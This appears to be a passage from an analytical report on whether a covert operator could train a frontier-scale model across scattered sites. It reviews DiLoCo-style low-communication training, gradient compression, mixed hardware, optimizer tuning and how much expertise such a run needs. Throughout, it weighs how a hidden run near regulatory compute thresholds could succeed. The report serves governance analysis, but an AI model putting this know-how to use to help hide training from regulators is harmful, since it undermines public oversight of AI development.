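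After a short interruption, a learner carries on with slightly old weights and picks up new fragments as they arrive. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, stores any fragments that arrive during the copying and applies them afterward. A new site can join in the same way. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Google started with four learners and at times used as many as 16. Training took 62 percent as long as with four learners throughout, and the model performed about as well. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80 percent as long, because it had to pause whenever chips joined.

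Google's headline result comes from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, in which the new method, with eight learners, achieved 88 percent goodput. A conventional run achieved 58 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27 percent if it had to wait for repairs. Frequent failures did little harm to the model. When Google trained real 5-billion-parameter models with simulated failures, the new method averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for conventional training without failures.

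These conditions were extreme, though. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about six times Meta's rate, so the cluster had a failure every 26 seconds. At 150,000 chips, the smallest size tested, the better conventional method already reached 88 percent. A covert run with 10,000 chips would gain very little from the extra resistance to failure.

A covert run would gain much more from the lower demand on its network. Douillard put the bandwidth needed between eight simulated data centres at 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The real 12-billion-parameter run across four American regions was about as fast as the same training in one place. Google's announcement says it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, but the research paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional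 project would have reserved extra bandwidth and nobody had done so here.

Letting learners work independently makes the run harder to debug. The result depends on which fragments arrive in time, so repeating the run would not normally reproduce a fault. Google's system therefore logs the order of events and can replay them exactly. Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe the method in enough detail for others to copy, but it relies on Pathways, Google's software for coordinating its chips. A team with different hardware would have to find or write a substitute.

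### Chips that do not match

An operator that quietly gathers chips from whatever sources it can find will probably end up with several types, which may differ in speed, memory and supported number formats. In a conventional run, the slowest chips limit the speed of the whole run unless the operator gives them less work.

Suppose two sites share a batch of 1,200 text samples. Site A can process 40 a second and site B 20. With 600 samples each, A finishes in 15 seconds and then waits another 15 for B. If A takes 800 samples and B takes 400, both finish in 20 seconds, and the run goes 50 percent faster on the same chips. The operator must then count A's average change twice as heavily as B's, because it comes from twice as many samples. Otherwise B's samples would have too much influence on the model.

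Limited memory can prevent such a neat division. If B's chips are too small to hold the model, B has to spread each replica over more chips or take fewer layers, and either option changes its speed. Number formats cause subtler problems. Newer chips save time by storing numbers in eight bits or fewer, which older ones may not support, and different chips can round the same sum differently. Engineers then can't catch silent errors by comparing results from two machines of different types, because the results may differ even when both machines are healthy.

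*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to train on mixed and unreliable machines. The system divides a model's layers into stages and assigns several machines to each. It sends each piece of work to the machine that has spent the least total time on work so far, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as much. If a machine disappears, its work goes to another at the same stage. Every five minutes, the system also checks for bottlenecks and moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest. In a simulation based on a 32-hour record of real machines joining and leaving, this rebalancing kept throughput in the final hour at 89 percent of the best possible, compared with 45 percent without it.

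Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model for about four weeks on 400 cheap rented chips that the cloud provider could take back at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 much better chips. It had a billion distinct weights but reused them, so training it took as much compute as training a 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate speed test, the cheap chips processed 17.6 samples a second, and a group of 56 better chips processed 16.9. Together, the two groups processed 27.3, or 79 percent of the sum of their separate speeds.

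The same work showed why slow links hold back big models less than small ones. When a model's layers become twice as wide, the arithmetic grows about fourfold but the data passing between stages only doubles. Over a link of 500 megabits a second, chips were busy 18 percent of the time with small layers and 82 percent of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, the chips working on GPT-3-sized layers were busy 60 percent of the time.

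Google later tested mixed chips with Decoupled DiLoCo, using two generations of its own chips, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added a further 10 percent of artificial variation. Settings turned out to matter a great deal:

| How the syncer waits | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
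| For one learner only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one learner, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the middle setting, every chip stayed busy and nothing crashed, but the model was much worse at understanding images. A team that judged its run by how busy the chips were would have missed the problem. Google has published the remedy, so the next team can copy it. The test trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, on 26 billion tokens, and each learner had only one type of chip.

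Chips from different makers are harder to combine because each maker supplies its own communication software. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a way to send data directly between the two companies' chips, which avoids slow copying through the machines' main processors. Pluralis trained its 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips, with mixed hardware, unreliable machines and slow connections, and had to write its own training library to do it. Using such a library takes much less expertise than writing one.

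In November 2026 Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on different types of chip at two sites about 9,000 miles apart. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes at least 145 milliseconds to cover that distance and return. Sending one full set of changes for a model of that size would take almost two minutes over a 5-gigabit link, which would barely slow a run that exchanged them every hour.

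Core Automation's model is nearly three times the size of the one Google trained across four regions, and 16 times the size of the one Google used to test mixed chips. It is strong evidence that a company much smaller than Google can make this combination work. It is weaker evidence about runs near the legal thresholds, because a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, almost three times as many as Marin used for its much larger model.

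### Which tasks still need experienced people

Published software and methods now cover most of the routine work. For each main task, the table lists what a competent team could reuse and what it would still have to work out itself.

| Task | Available from others | Still needs experienced judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a crash | Monitoring, restarts and a formula for how often to save | Little, unless restarts keep failing |
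| Finding silent errors | Automatic checks, tested on small models | Tracing the cause in a large run |
| Coping with late or missing sites | Methods for merging, leaving and rejoining | Adapting them to other hardware, and checking the model's quality |
| Using mixed chips | Load balancing and some links between makers | Differences in rounding, memory and communication software |
| Fixing bugs in the training code | Repairs that other teams have published | Nearly all new bugs |
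| Deciding whether to stop a run | Training records from earlier projects | Most of the decision |

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the difficult work that hardware faults would cause. If a run at the European threshold has 140 interruptions, and 5.5 percent involve silent or numerical errors, as Meta found, about eight would need a person to investigate. Since Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, those eight might come from one or two bad machines. If each takes a few hours to a few days to investigate, one or two good engineers could probably handle them.

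Bugs are the larger uncertainty, because their number depends on how much of the software is new. A team that reuses a proven system on one type of chip may meet few bugs, while a team that writes its own system for mixed chips and slow links could face many and have nobody outside to ask. OpenAI's staff later guessed that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, but they had in mind a team that already had OpenAI's software and experience. A covert operator's need for expert engineers therefore depends less on how many machines fail than on how much its system differs from one that others have already debugged.

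## Tuning the optimizer when sites rarely synchronize

A team can keep every chip running and still end up with a poor model, because low-communication training adds several settings that ordinary training doesn't have. Choosing them badly seldom stops the run. More often, the run finishes but produces a worse model than the same amount of computing could have.

### How DiLoCo merges the replicas

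An optimizer is the rule that decides how far to move each weight after a batch of text. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that uses two of them. Each replica copies the shared weights, θ, and takes H steps alone with an inner optimizer, usually AdamW, the standard choice for language models. Replica i finishes with weights θᵢ. The replicas then exchange their changes, and the outer optimizer combines them:

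outer gradient: Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ) over all replicas

momentum: m = β × (previous m) + Δ

new shared weights = θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

Here α is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size, and β is the outer momentum, which sets how much of the earlier updates carries over. Every replica then starts its next H steps from the new shared weights.

Take a model with a single weight whose best value is 8, starting at 10, and two replicas. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Suppose the replicas reach 9.2 and 8.8 in the first round. Their changes are 0.8 and 1.2, so Δ = 1.0 and m = 1.0, and the new weight is

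10 − 0.7 × (1.0 + 0.9 × 1.0) = 8.67

Simply averaging the replicas would have given 9.0, so the outer optimizer has moved faster. In the second round the replicas reach 8.27 and 8.07. Now Δ = 0.5 and m = 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the new weight is

8.67 − 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 1.4) = 7.44

The weight has overshot 8, although neither replica did. Even if both replicas then moved 0.3 back toward 8, the stored momentum would carry the weight further away, to about 7.04.

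In real models, the extra speed is usually worth the risk. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo to a loss of 2.76, compared with 2.87 without outer momentum. But theory offers limited help in choosing the values, because the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Engineers therefore find good settings mostly by experiment.

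### What a bad setting does to the loss

| Setting | What goes wrong | How it shows in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between exchanges (H) | Too many, and the replicas drift apart | A higher final loss, with no sudden change |
| Number of replicas | Too many, and each learns from small, noisy batches | A higher final loss |
| Outer learning rate | Too low wastes progress; too high overshoots | A slow fall, a plateau or spikes |
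| Outer momentum | Too high, and old updates push the weights too far | Spikes, then a loss that climbs without limit |
| Batch size | Too large, and the same text yields fewer updates | A higher final loss |
| Compression | Too strong, and the exchange loses what the replicas learned | Anything from a slight rise to near-total failure |

The gradual failures are easy to miss. With eight replicas, Sarfi and colleagues' DiLoCo model finished with a loss of 2.76 when the replicas synchronized every 15 steps and 2.87 when they synchronized every 100. With 32 replicas, the losses were 2.82 and 3.05. Ordinary training on the same text reached 2.69. All of these runs finished, and an engineer who saw only the worst run's loss curve would have had little reason to suspect a problem. To notice it, the engineer would need a comparison run or experience of what a model of that size should achieve.

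Momentum can cause much more visible failures, especially when updates arrive late. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) tested late updates with what it gives as the default outer settings for Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. A billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 297, while guessing at random among 32,000 tokens would give about 10.4. Turning momentum off and lowering the learning rate reduced the loss to 7.6, still far worse than the 2.46 that Charles and colleagues got from ordinary training at a similar size. Google has trained larger models successfully with Decoupled DiLoCo, so the delays in this test were probably harsher than those in Google's runs.

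*Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) reports that high momentum ruined the training of a 150-million-parameter model on two replicas, particularly when the replicas exchanged changes rarely. Resetting the momentum every few rounds largely fixed this and made training less sensitive to the exact settings. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training and corrects the outer momentum and learning rate to match. Methods like these do some of the tuning that an experienced engineer would otherwise do.

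Some spikes in error during training are harmless, and an engineer who stops the run for them wastes time. When Douillard and colleagues switched a partly trained model to DiLoCo, its perplexity (a measure of error calculated from the loss) jumped because they deliberately warmed up the inner learning rate, which improved the final model. They also discarded exchanges at random to imitate network failures. This caused temporary spikes, but even when each replica lost half of its exchanges, final perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse.

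Combining published techniques can cause failures that aren't described in any of the papers. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent a few layers of the model at a time and let the replicas continue training during the exchange. In a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent, and they recommended a delay of no more than five. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce only the overlap, at 1.5 billion parameters and with a delay of five steps. Training diverged after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the original paper's values for H and the outer learning rate.

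The likely explanation is that sending a few layers at a time had kept the original system stable. Researchers trying to reproduce it found small ambiguities in the published pseudocode, and Google had released no code, so they wrote to the inventors to check the details. A covert team could not safely contact the inventors, but it could copy the whole published system instead of one part, and it could find a failure this quick in a short trial.

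### How much small runs can predict

Trial runs are useful only if the best settings for a small model also suit a large one. Charles and colleagues at Google tested this with seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on one, two, four and eight replicas. For every combination they searched for the best inner learning rate, outer learning rate and batch size. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, without tuning those models.

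The outer learning rate was the easiest to predict. Above about 335 million parameters, its best value depended only on the number of replicas and on H, so a team can find it on a small model and reuse it on larger ones. The best inner learning rate and batch size changed with model size, but along fairly regular curves. When the researchers set aside the 2.4-billion-parameter results and predicted them from the smaller models, the better of their two methods missed the best inner learning rate by about 20 percent on average, which is less than the gap between neighbouring values in their search.

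DiLoCo also tolerated large batches better than ordinary training, which leaves more room for error in that setting. The cost in quality depended on the number of replicas and shrank as models grew:

| Parameters | Loss in ordinary training | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
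| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With two replicas, the largest models did slightly better than in ordinary training. With four, the penalty relative to ordinary training seems to have stopped shrinking as models grew, though it was tiny. The losses imply penalties of 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. Either the benefit of scale levels off, or the predicted settings were slightly worse than tuned ones would have been.

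Trials of this kind take little compute compared with a run at the legal thresholds. Training the 2.4-billion-parameter model once took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a hundred such trials would use less than 1 percent of 10^25 FLOP. An operator with enough chips for the main run can therefore find many settings by systematic search, which requires patience and competent engineering more than rare intuition.

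Epoch AI translated the loss figures into compute and concluded that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. A rough check uses the study's own curve for ordinary training, in which loss falls with model size to the power 0.0953. Compute grows with the square of model size, because larger models also train on more text. The penalty is then

extra compute = (loss ratio)^(2 / 0.0953) ≈ (loss ratio)^21

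At 35 million parameters, making up for a 3.9 percent higher loss takes about 2.2 times the compute (1.039^21). At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss is only 1.1 percent higher, and making up for it takes about 1.25 times the compute. Epoch AI's figure lies between these two multiples and may be too pessimistic for large models.

Epoch AI also estimated, "naively" in its own word, that 10,000 replicas would need six times the compute. This assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the total is 1.5^4.4, or roughly 6. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas, so most of this extrapolation is not supported by data.

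Results from other teams suggest that the penalty can grow much faster. Sarfi and colleagues' DiLoCo model reached 2.93 with 32 replicas exchanging changes every 50 steps, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. By the same rough conversion, that is a sixfold penalty. Sarfi and colleagues used different text and batch sizes, so the conversion could be well off, but the comparison still shows that the penalty depends heavily on choices other than the number of replicas.

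*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the cause to the inner optimizer, based on tests with 8 to 96 replicas. If the total batch stays the same, adding replicas gives each one less text per step, which makes its gradient estimates noisier. AdamW then rescales those estimates before they are averaged across replicas. In an extreme case, an optimizer would keep only the direction of each change. If one replica's data called for a change of +3 and another's for −1, ordinary training, which averages first, would get +1 and move the weight up. Two replicas working separately would move it up and down by equal amounts, which average to zero.

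Belilovsky and colleagues reduced this problem with inner optimizers that even out the noise across directions. At 96 replicas, the best of them lost up to 6 percent less quality, relative to ordinary training, than existing methods did. They also found that AdamW's memory of past gradients needs adjusting as the number of replicas grows, which earlier work on DiLoCo had not studied. Three years after the original DiLoCo paper, researchers were still finding basic rules for training with many replicas.

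### Compressing the exchange 146 times

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still sends a number for every weight in the model. Compression makes each exchange smaller. In their 2025 work on streaming, Douillard and colleagues stored each number in four bits instead of the usual 32, without any measurable loss of quality. Leaving out some of the numbers made the model noticeably worse.

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, leaves out nearly all of them. Each replica keeps a store, e, of changes it has not yet sent. After every round it does the following:

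add the new changes: e = β × (previous e) + Δ

send the largest values: s = compressed version of the largest entries in e

keep the rest: e = e − s

With error feedback, small changes in the same direction accumulate until they are large enough to send. The outer optimizer then averages the changes the replicas sent and applies the result without momentum of its own.

Dropping outer momentum was essential to SparseLoCo. When Sarfi and colleagues made normal DiLoCo send only the same selection of large values, quality fell sharply, with or without error feedback, which stores the unsent changes. They think outer momentum kept moving the model in the directions of the few large values and outweighed the others. Error feedback carries information from one round to the next, so it can replace momentum. With eight replicas and 15 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while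 sending about 3 percent of the values, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training.

The method worked as well with two bits per value as with 32, but using one bit raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79. The best share of values to send also rose when exchanges were less frequent. With 100 steps between exchanges, sending 3 percent gave a loss of 2.96, while sending 12.5 percent gave 2.85. A team that reused a share tuned for more frequent exchanges would have lost quality without any warning.

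Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B over the internet. For each block of 4,096 weights, a replica sent 64 values, with two bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. The saving compared with sending every change in 32 bits is

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

Each replica also took 30 steps between exchanges, so total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than if it had sent full changes after every step. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average after 20 minutes of computing. Prime Intellect had used plain DiLoCo with eight-bit numbers to train INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of computing.

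### Whether the finished models are worse

Small experiments can compare two methods on the same data, but no one has repeated Covenant-72B's training in a data centre, so its benchmark scores reflect the text, the model's design and the final stages of training as well as the optimizer. It did better than K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from a conventional cluster, on three of seven tests and worse on four. K2 had trained on about a quarter more text. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, and acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. The scores rule out a disastrous loss of quality, but a compute penalty of 1.5 could easily go undetected.

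The evidence from smaller models is mixed. Kryś and colleagues found in mid-2025 that decentralized models scored below others of similar size. But comparing by size can put decentralized models at a disadvantage, because a well-funded company may train a model of the same size on many times more text. Epoch AI compared models by compute and estimated that INTELLECT-1's overall capability was close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute at about the same time. By that comparison, the decentralized run doesn't look especially inefficient, although a single pair of models is weak evidence.

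INTELLECT-2 raised more serious doubts. Kryś and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmarking study by Hochlehnert and others in which the model seemed to perform worse than QwQ-32B, the model Prime Intellect had trained further to create it. Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether decentralization was responsible, because the same study questioned methods used in this kind of training more generally.

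INTELLECT-2 also differed from DiLoCo pretraining in that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and then learns from the attempts that scored well. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and most of the work was generating attempts. Because updates take time to reach distant machines, such systems often use a copy of the model that is two to five steps out of date. That could harm learning, but so could poor problems or poor scoring, even in a single building. Repeating the training in one data centre would show whether the out-of-date copies were the cause. Until then, the result is a reason for caution about decentralized reinforcement learning, but it provides very little evidence about whether a team can tune an outer optimizer.

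### Where the published rules run out

| Work | Parameters | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | 60 to 400 million | up to 64 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 35 million to 4 billion | 2 in the main tests |
| DiLoCo scaling laws, tuned models | 35 million to 2.4 billion | 1 to 8 |
| DiLoCo scaling laws, predicted settings | 4 and 10 billion | 1, 2 and 4 |
| SparseLoCo, comparisons with other methods | 178 million to 2 billion | 8 to 32 |
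| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 |

The original DiLoCo was tested with 64 replicas, but those beyond the first 8 helped little. Each replica brought its own data and computing, so going from 8 to 64 used eight times as much of both but improved perplexity by less than 1 percent.

A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would train a much larger model than any in the table. These studies mostly used about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, the model would have roughly 290 billion parameters, 29 times as many as the largest in the scaling-law study and four times as many as Covenant-72B. The number of replicas is less of a problem for an organization with a few large sites. Each site can train one replica by conventional methods, however many chips it has, so eight sites need only eight replicas. A project that pools thousands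 of small machines would be outside the tested range in both model size and number of replicas.

Covenant-72B shows the kind of judgment a team needs when it trains at a scale beyond published comparisons. Covenant AI had already run SparseLoCo on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the published comparisons with ordinary training stopped at 2 billion, and the team had to change two planned settings during the larger run. Fewer contributors took part than expected, so the team held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. Much later, the loss and several other measures stopped improving, and the team cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The scaling laws offered no guidance for this cut, since Charles and colleagues kept the outer learning rate constant throughout each run.

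An inexperienced team might have tried the same remedy, because lowering the learning rate is a common response to a plateau, and a team can undo a bad guess by going back to a saved checkpoint. But all four of SparseLoCo's inventors worked on the Covenant run, so we can't tell from it how well people who had only read about the method would have managed at that scale.

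## How much of the skill can be learned from papers, code and courses

Sociologists of science have long asked whether people can do difficult technical work from written instructions alone. They have reached different answers for their best-known cases, lasers and nuclear weapons.

### Lasers and weapons design

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build one, and traced where each laboratory had got its information. None succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and advice from someone who had never built one was not enough. Collins later watched an experienced builder struggle to make a second laser work, partly because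 the length of certain wires mattered a great deal and a circuit diagram doesn't show it.

The study covered only a handful of laboratories, when the design was new. The laboratories that sought out contacts may also have been the most determined, so Collins could not show that a patient team would have failed without help. The barrier also did not last, because companies were soon selling ready-made TEA lasers.

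For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and former weapons laboratory staff and compared the histories of several national programmes. Designers told them that calculations and computer models left a lot to judgment, which newcomers acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could be lost if testing stopped and the designers retired, and that a later generation would then have to recreate it.

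But experts have reasons to rate their own judgment highly, and these laboratories had an interest in continued funding. In the national histories, new programmes often took years even when a weapon was known to be possible, but they spent much of that time obtaining materials, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. The same problem arises in frontier AI, where organizations that lack experienced engineers usually lack chips as well.

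By contrast, the Nth Country Experiment suggests that trained people can learn a lot from published work. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from the open literature. They had recent doctorates but no weapons experience or access to secret information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the three people who took part had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

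Nobody built the physicists' design. When they described a test they wanted to run, specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. A real newcomer would have had to run those tests at its own expense and would sometimes have misread the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that able people can learn design from published work, but much weaker evidence that they could have made the design work. Collins's laser builders had a design from the start, and their difficulties began when they tried to make it work.

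### How software differs from a laser

Engineers can copy code exactly. If Collins's laboratories had been copying software, the copy would have included the right wire lengths, whether or not anyone knew they mattered. Papers can leave out such details. Researchers who tried to reproduce Google's overlapping exchanges had to ask Google about details that a working program would have settled.

Software mistakes at small scale also take little time and equipment to correct. A team can run its training program on eight chips, watch it fail, change a line and try again the same afternoon. Weapons designers had no comparable way to test their work, and even the laser builders had to rebuild hardware between attempts.

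Small trials can miss rare faults, though. Suppose a bug occurs once in every million chip-hours. A one-day trial on 64 chips uses 1,536 chip-hours and would have about a 0.15 percent chance of revealing it. A run at the European threshold uses about 7 million chip-hours and would encounter it about seven times. The summing error that OpenAI investigated while training GPT-4.5 was also rare.

Other faults never occur on a small system, however long the trial lasts. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) gives two examples from Argonne National Laboratory. Starting PyTorch means opening thousands of small files, which takes seconds on a laptop. When 50,000 processes do it at once, they overwhelm the shared storage, and the job can wait many minutes before its first step. Argonne's engineers also tried saving checkpoints while training continued. On more than 512 machines, the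 saving competed with training for the same network and crashed the job, so they now limit how many machines save at once. The fixes for both problems are public, and another team can apply them in a day.

Someone who copies a program doesn't learn why its developers made each choice, and the program may behave differently on other machines. Engineers also tend to leave the messy parts of their work out of their publications. Nous Research published *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* because debugging sessions and "2 AM fixes" rarely reach polished papers. Public logbooks, such as Meta's for OPT-175B, also let a reader follow what engineers saw, what they tried and whether it worked. Such records put some tacit knowledge in writing, but a reader still has to recognize the same problem when it appears in a different form.

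### Five to ten people, with OpenAI's code

The most quoted estimate of how small a training team can be comes from OpenAI. In an April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, chief executive Sam Altman said the model had taken hundreds of people to build, then asked what the smallest team from OpenAI was that could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people.

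Altman asked about a team that could use everything OpenAI knew and all of its systems. Paino had in mind a GPT-4-class model that OpenAI had already trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 project, using far fewer people. The estimate therefore shows how little work remains once an organization has built the software, collected the data and learned from its failures. A covert operator that hired ten of these people without their code would gain their experience but would have to rebuild or replace the systems they were used to.

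Another speaker, Daniel Selsam, said that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. Outsiders already know roughly what size of model works, how much text it needs and what loss to expect, so they can avoid many of the dead ends that occupied the hundreds of people who did the original work.

Marin, the open project with ten full-time employees, is the closest outside comparison. Its planned compute of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP was about an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Ten people can therefore manage a large conventional run without OpenAI's software. But Marin had spent more than a year building its own code and training smaller models, and it publicly asked for outside help. The evidence supports an estimate of five to ten people to staff a mature project, but a team starting with only published papers would need more people or more time.

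### What outsiders managed with public tools

Public tools for training large models have improved quickly. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reports that PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius used TorchTitan, a free training program, to run DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Nvidia chips. They raised training speed by 41 percent with other free software. The faster number format they used didn't harm learning in a 1,500-step test, but they ran that test only on a 16-billion-parameter version. In October 2026 the research institute Ai2 released another free system, designed for models of up to about a trillion parameters (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*).

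A team that downloads such a program can still have a lot of work to do. Domyn, an Italian company, worked with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization to set up a model in TorchTitan with 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. They used JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of projects share. Simpson reports that each chip processed 90 tokens a second at first and about 1,300 after the team's changes.

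The team measured the speed on groups of 384 chips, each group holding one replica. At the higher speed, a group would take about 14 months to process 18 trillion tokens, the amount Marin used, compared with more than 16 years at the original speed. An operator with the same chips and the same free program, but without people able to make these changes, could not in practice have completed the run.

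Much of the trouble came from the machine's design, because the links between its computers are 36 times slower than the link between each chip and its own main processor. The team rearranged the optimizer's work to remove most of its communication, moved some intermediate results into the main processor's memory, and changed when one operation ran, which freed about 14 gigabytes on each chip. Only people who could read and alter the training software could have done this. The team contributed improvements to TorchTitan and PyTorch, though, so another team on a similar machine can start from a much better position.

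Domyn also had earlier experience building large models. NVIDIA says the company had earlier struggled to get thousands of chips and support for large-scale training software, and developed its Colosseum model in a joint project with NVIDIA. Domyn (2026) also describes building Domyn-Large, a model for banks and other regulated businesses. The JUPITER result shows that an experienced company can reach a trillion parameters on one machine using public software. However, the result comes from experiments on the training setup, which are a much shorter test than months of continuous training.

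*Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* (Tong and Zheng, 2026) describes thousands of hours spent debugging, profiling and speeding up training on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Google lent the two university researchers free of charge. They wanted to keep existing PyTorch code, so they used TorchXLA, a program that translates it for TPUs. Adapting a working script took weeks, which was faster than rewriting it, but getting it to run well was harder.

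One problem was that TorchXLA prepares a separate plan of calculation for each shape of data. The training data mixed text with varying numbers of images, so almost every batch had a new shape and needed a new plan. Adding blank images until every sample had the same number cut the time per step from minutes to milliseconds. In another case, the program should have given the weights small random starting values, with a typical spread of 0.028, but it produced values in the billions without any warning. An error like this can waste days before anyone looks at the weights.

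Tong and Zheng spent months getting one method of dividing a model among the chips to work, and never got the more flexible version to outperform a simpler one. They published the code for their fixes, so a reader could avoid the image problem in an afternoon. Some of their advice will soon be out of date, because the commands for TPUs change often. Their setup was also unusual. Far more teams use PyTorch on Nvidia's chips, so an operator who did the same would meet fewer undocumented problems. An operator with a mixture of less common chips could easily lose as many months as Tong and Zheng did.

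Argonne teaches this work openly. In August 2026, Foreman taught a class of about 90 minutes for people who knew supercomputers but might be new to training language models. It covered how to prepare and mix text, divide a model among chips, choose a learning rate, save checkpoints and restart after failures. Students also got links to the software. One free tool monitors a job's output and restarts the job if the output stops. On a Friday evening in May, it stopped a run that had hung without an error message, replaced one machine that might have been at fault and restarted the run with nobody present.

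The same slides record what Argonne had and hadn't trained. It had completed models with 2 billion parameters, one of them on 7.8 trillion tokens. That took about

6 × 2 × 10^9 × 7.8 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

which is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Two attempts at a 20-billion-parameter model had processed 3 and 13 percent of their planned text. One had sat in a queue for weeks because of a leftover marker from an earlier job.

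Argonne tried three optimizers on an 80-billion-parameter model, and training broke down at steps 5, 9 and 14. The last attempt alone used about 6,100 machine-hours. The loss was still flat one step before the failure, so the usual loss curve gave no warning. Foreman traces the failures to the limited precision of the 16-bit number format in such a wide model, and recommends raising the learning rate more slowly and capping the size of each update. A common rule for adjusting the learning rate to a larger batch had caused training to break down at step 7 instead of step 29.

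Argonne resembles a newcomer with plenty of chips unusually closely. Its Aurora supercomputer has more than 60,000 of them, and its staff are experts in running large machines. They still got stuck at 20 and 80 billion parameters, which gives some support to the idea that talent is a limit. But the advice that came out of Foreman's 80-billion-parameter failure fits on one slide. Much of the delay could also be because the training team has to share Aurora with other scientists and wait its turn, and because it uses Intel chips, which are poorly supported and which few AI developers use.

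All three teams worked on single machines or in single data centres, so none had to merge replicas over slow links. Their progress is therefore evidence about the conventional part of a covert run. A case on the cryptocurrency network Bittensor at first looks like better evidence about the multi-site part.

### What happened to Subnet 3 after Covenant left

Bittensor pays people in its own currency for contributing computing work. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task and payment rules. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, trained Covenant-72B there, and published both the method and the code. If strangers had then taken over the subnet and used that method and code to train a larger model, that would have been strong evidence that published methods are enough without the people who developed them.

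Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a network promoted as having no single owner. Dare said Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets and shut the team out of moderating its own channels. Steeves denied being able to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Dare said the company would continue its training work elsewhere.

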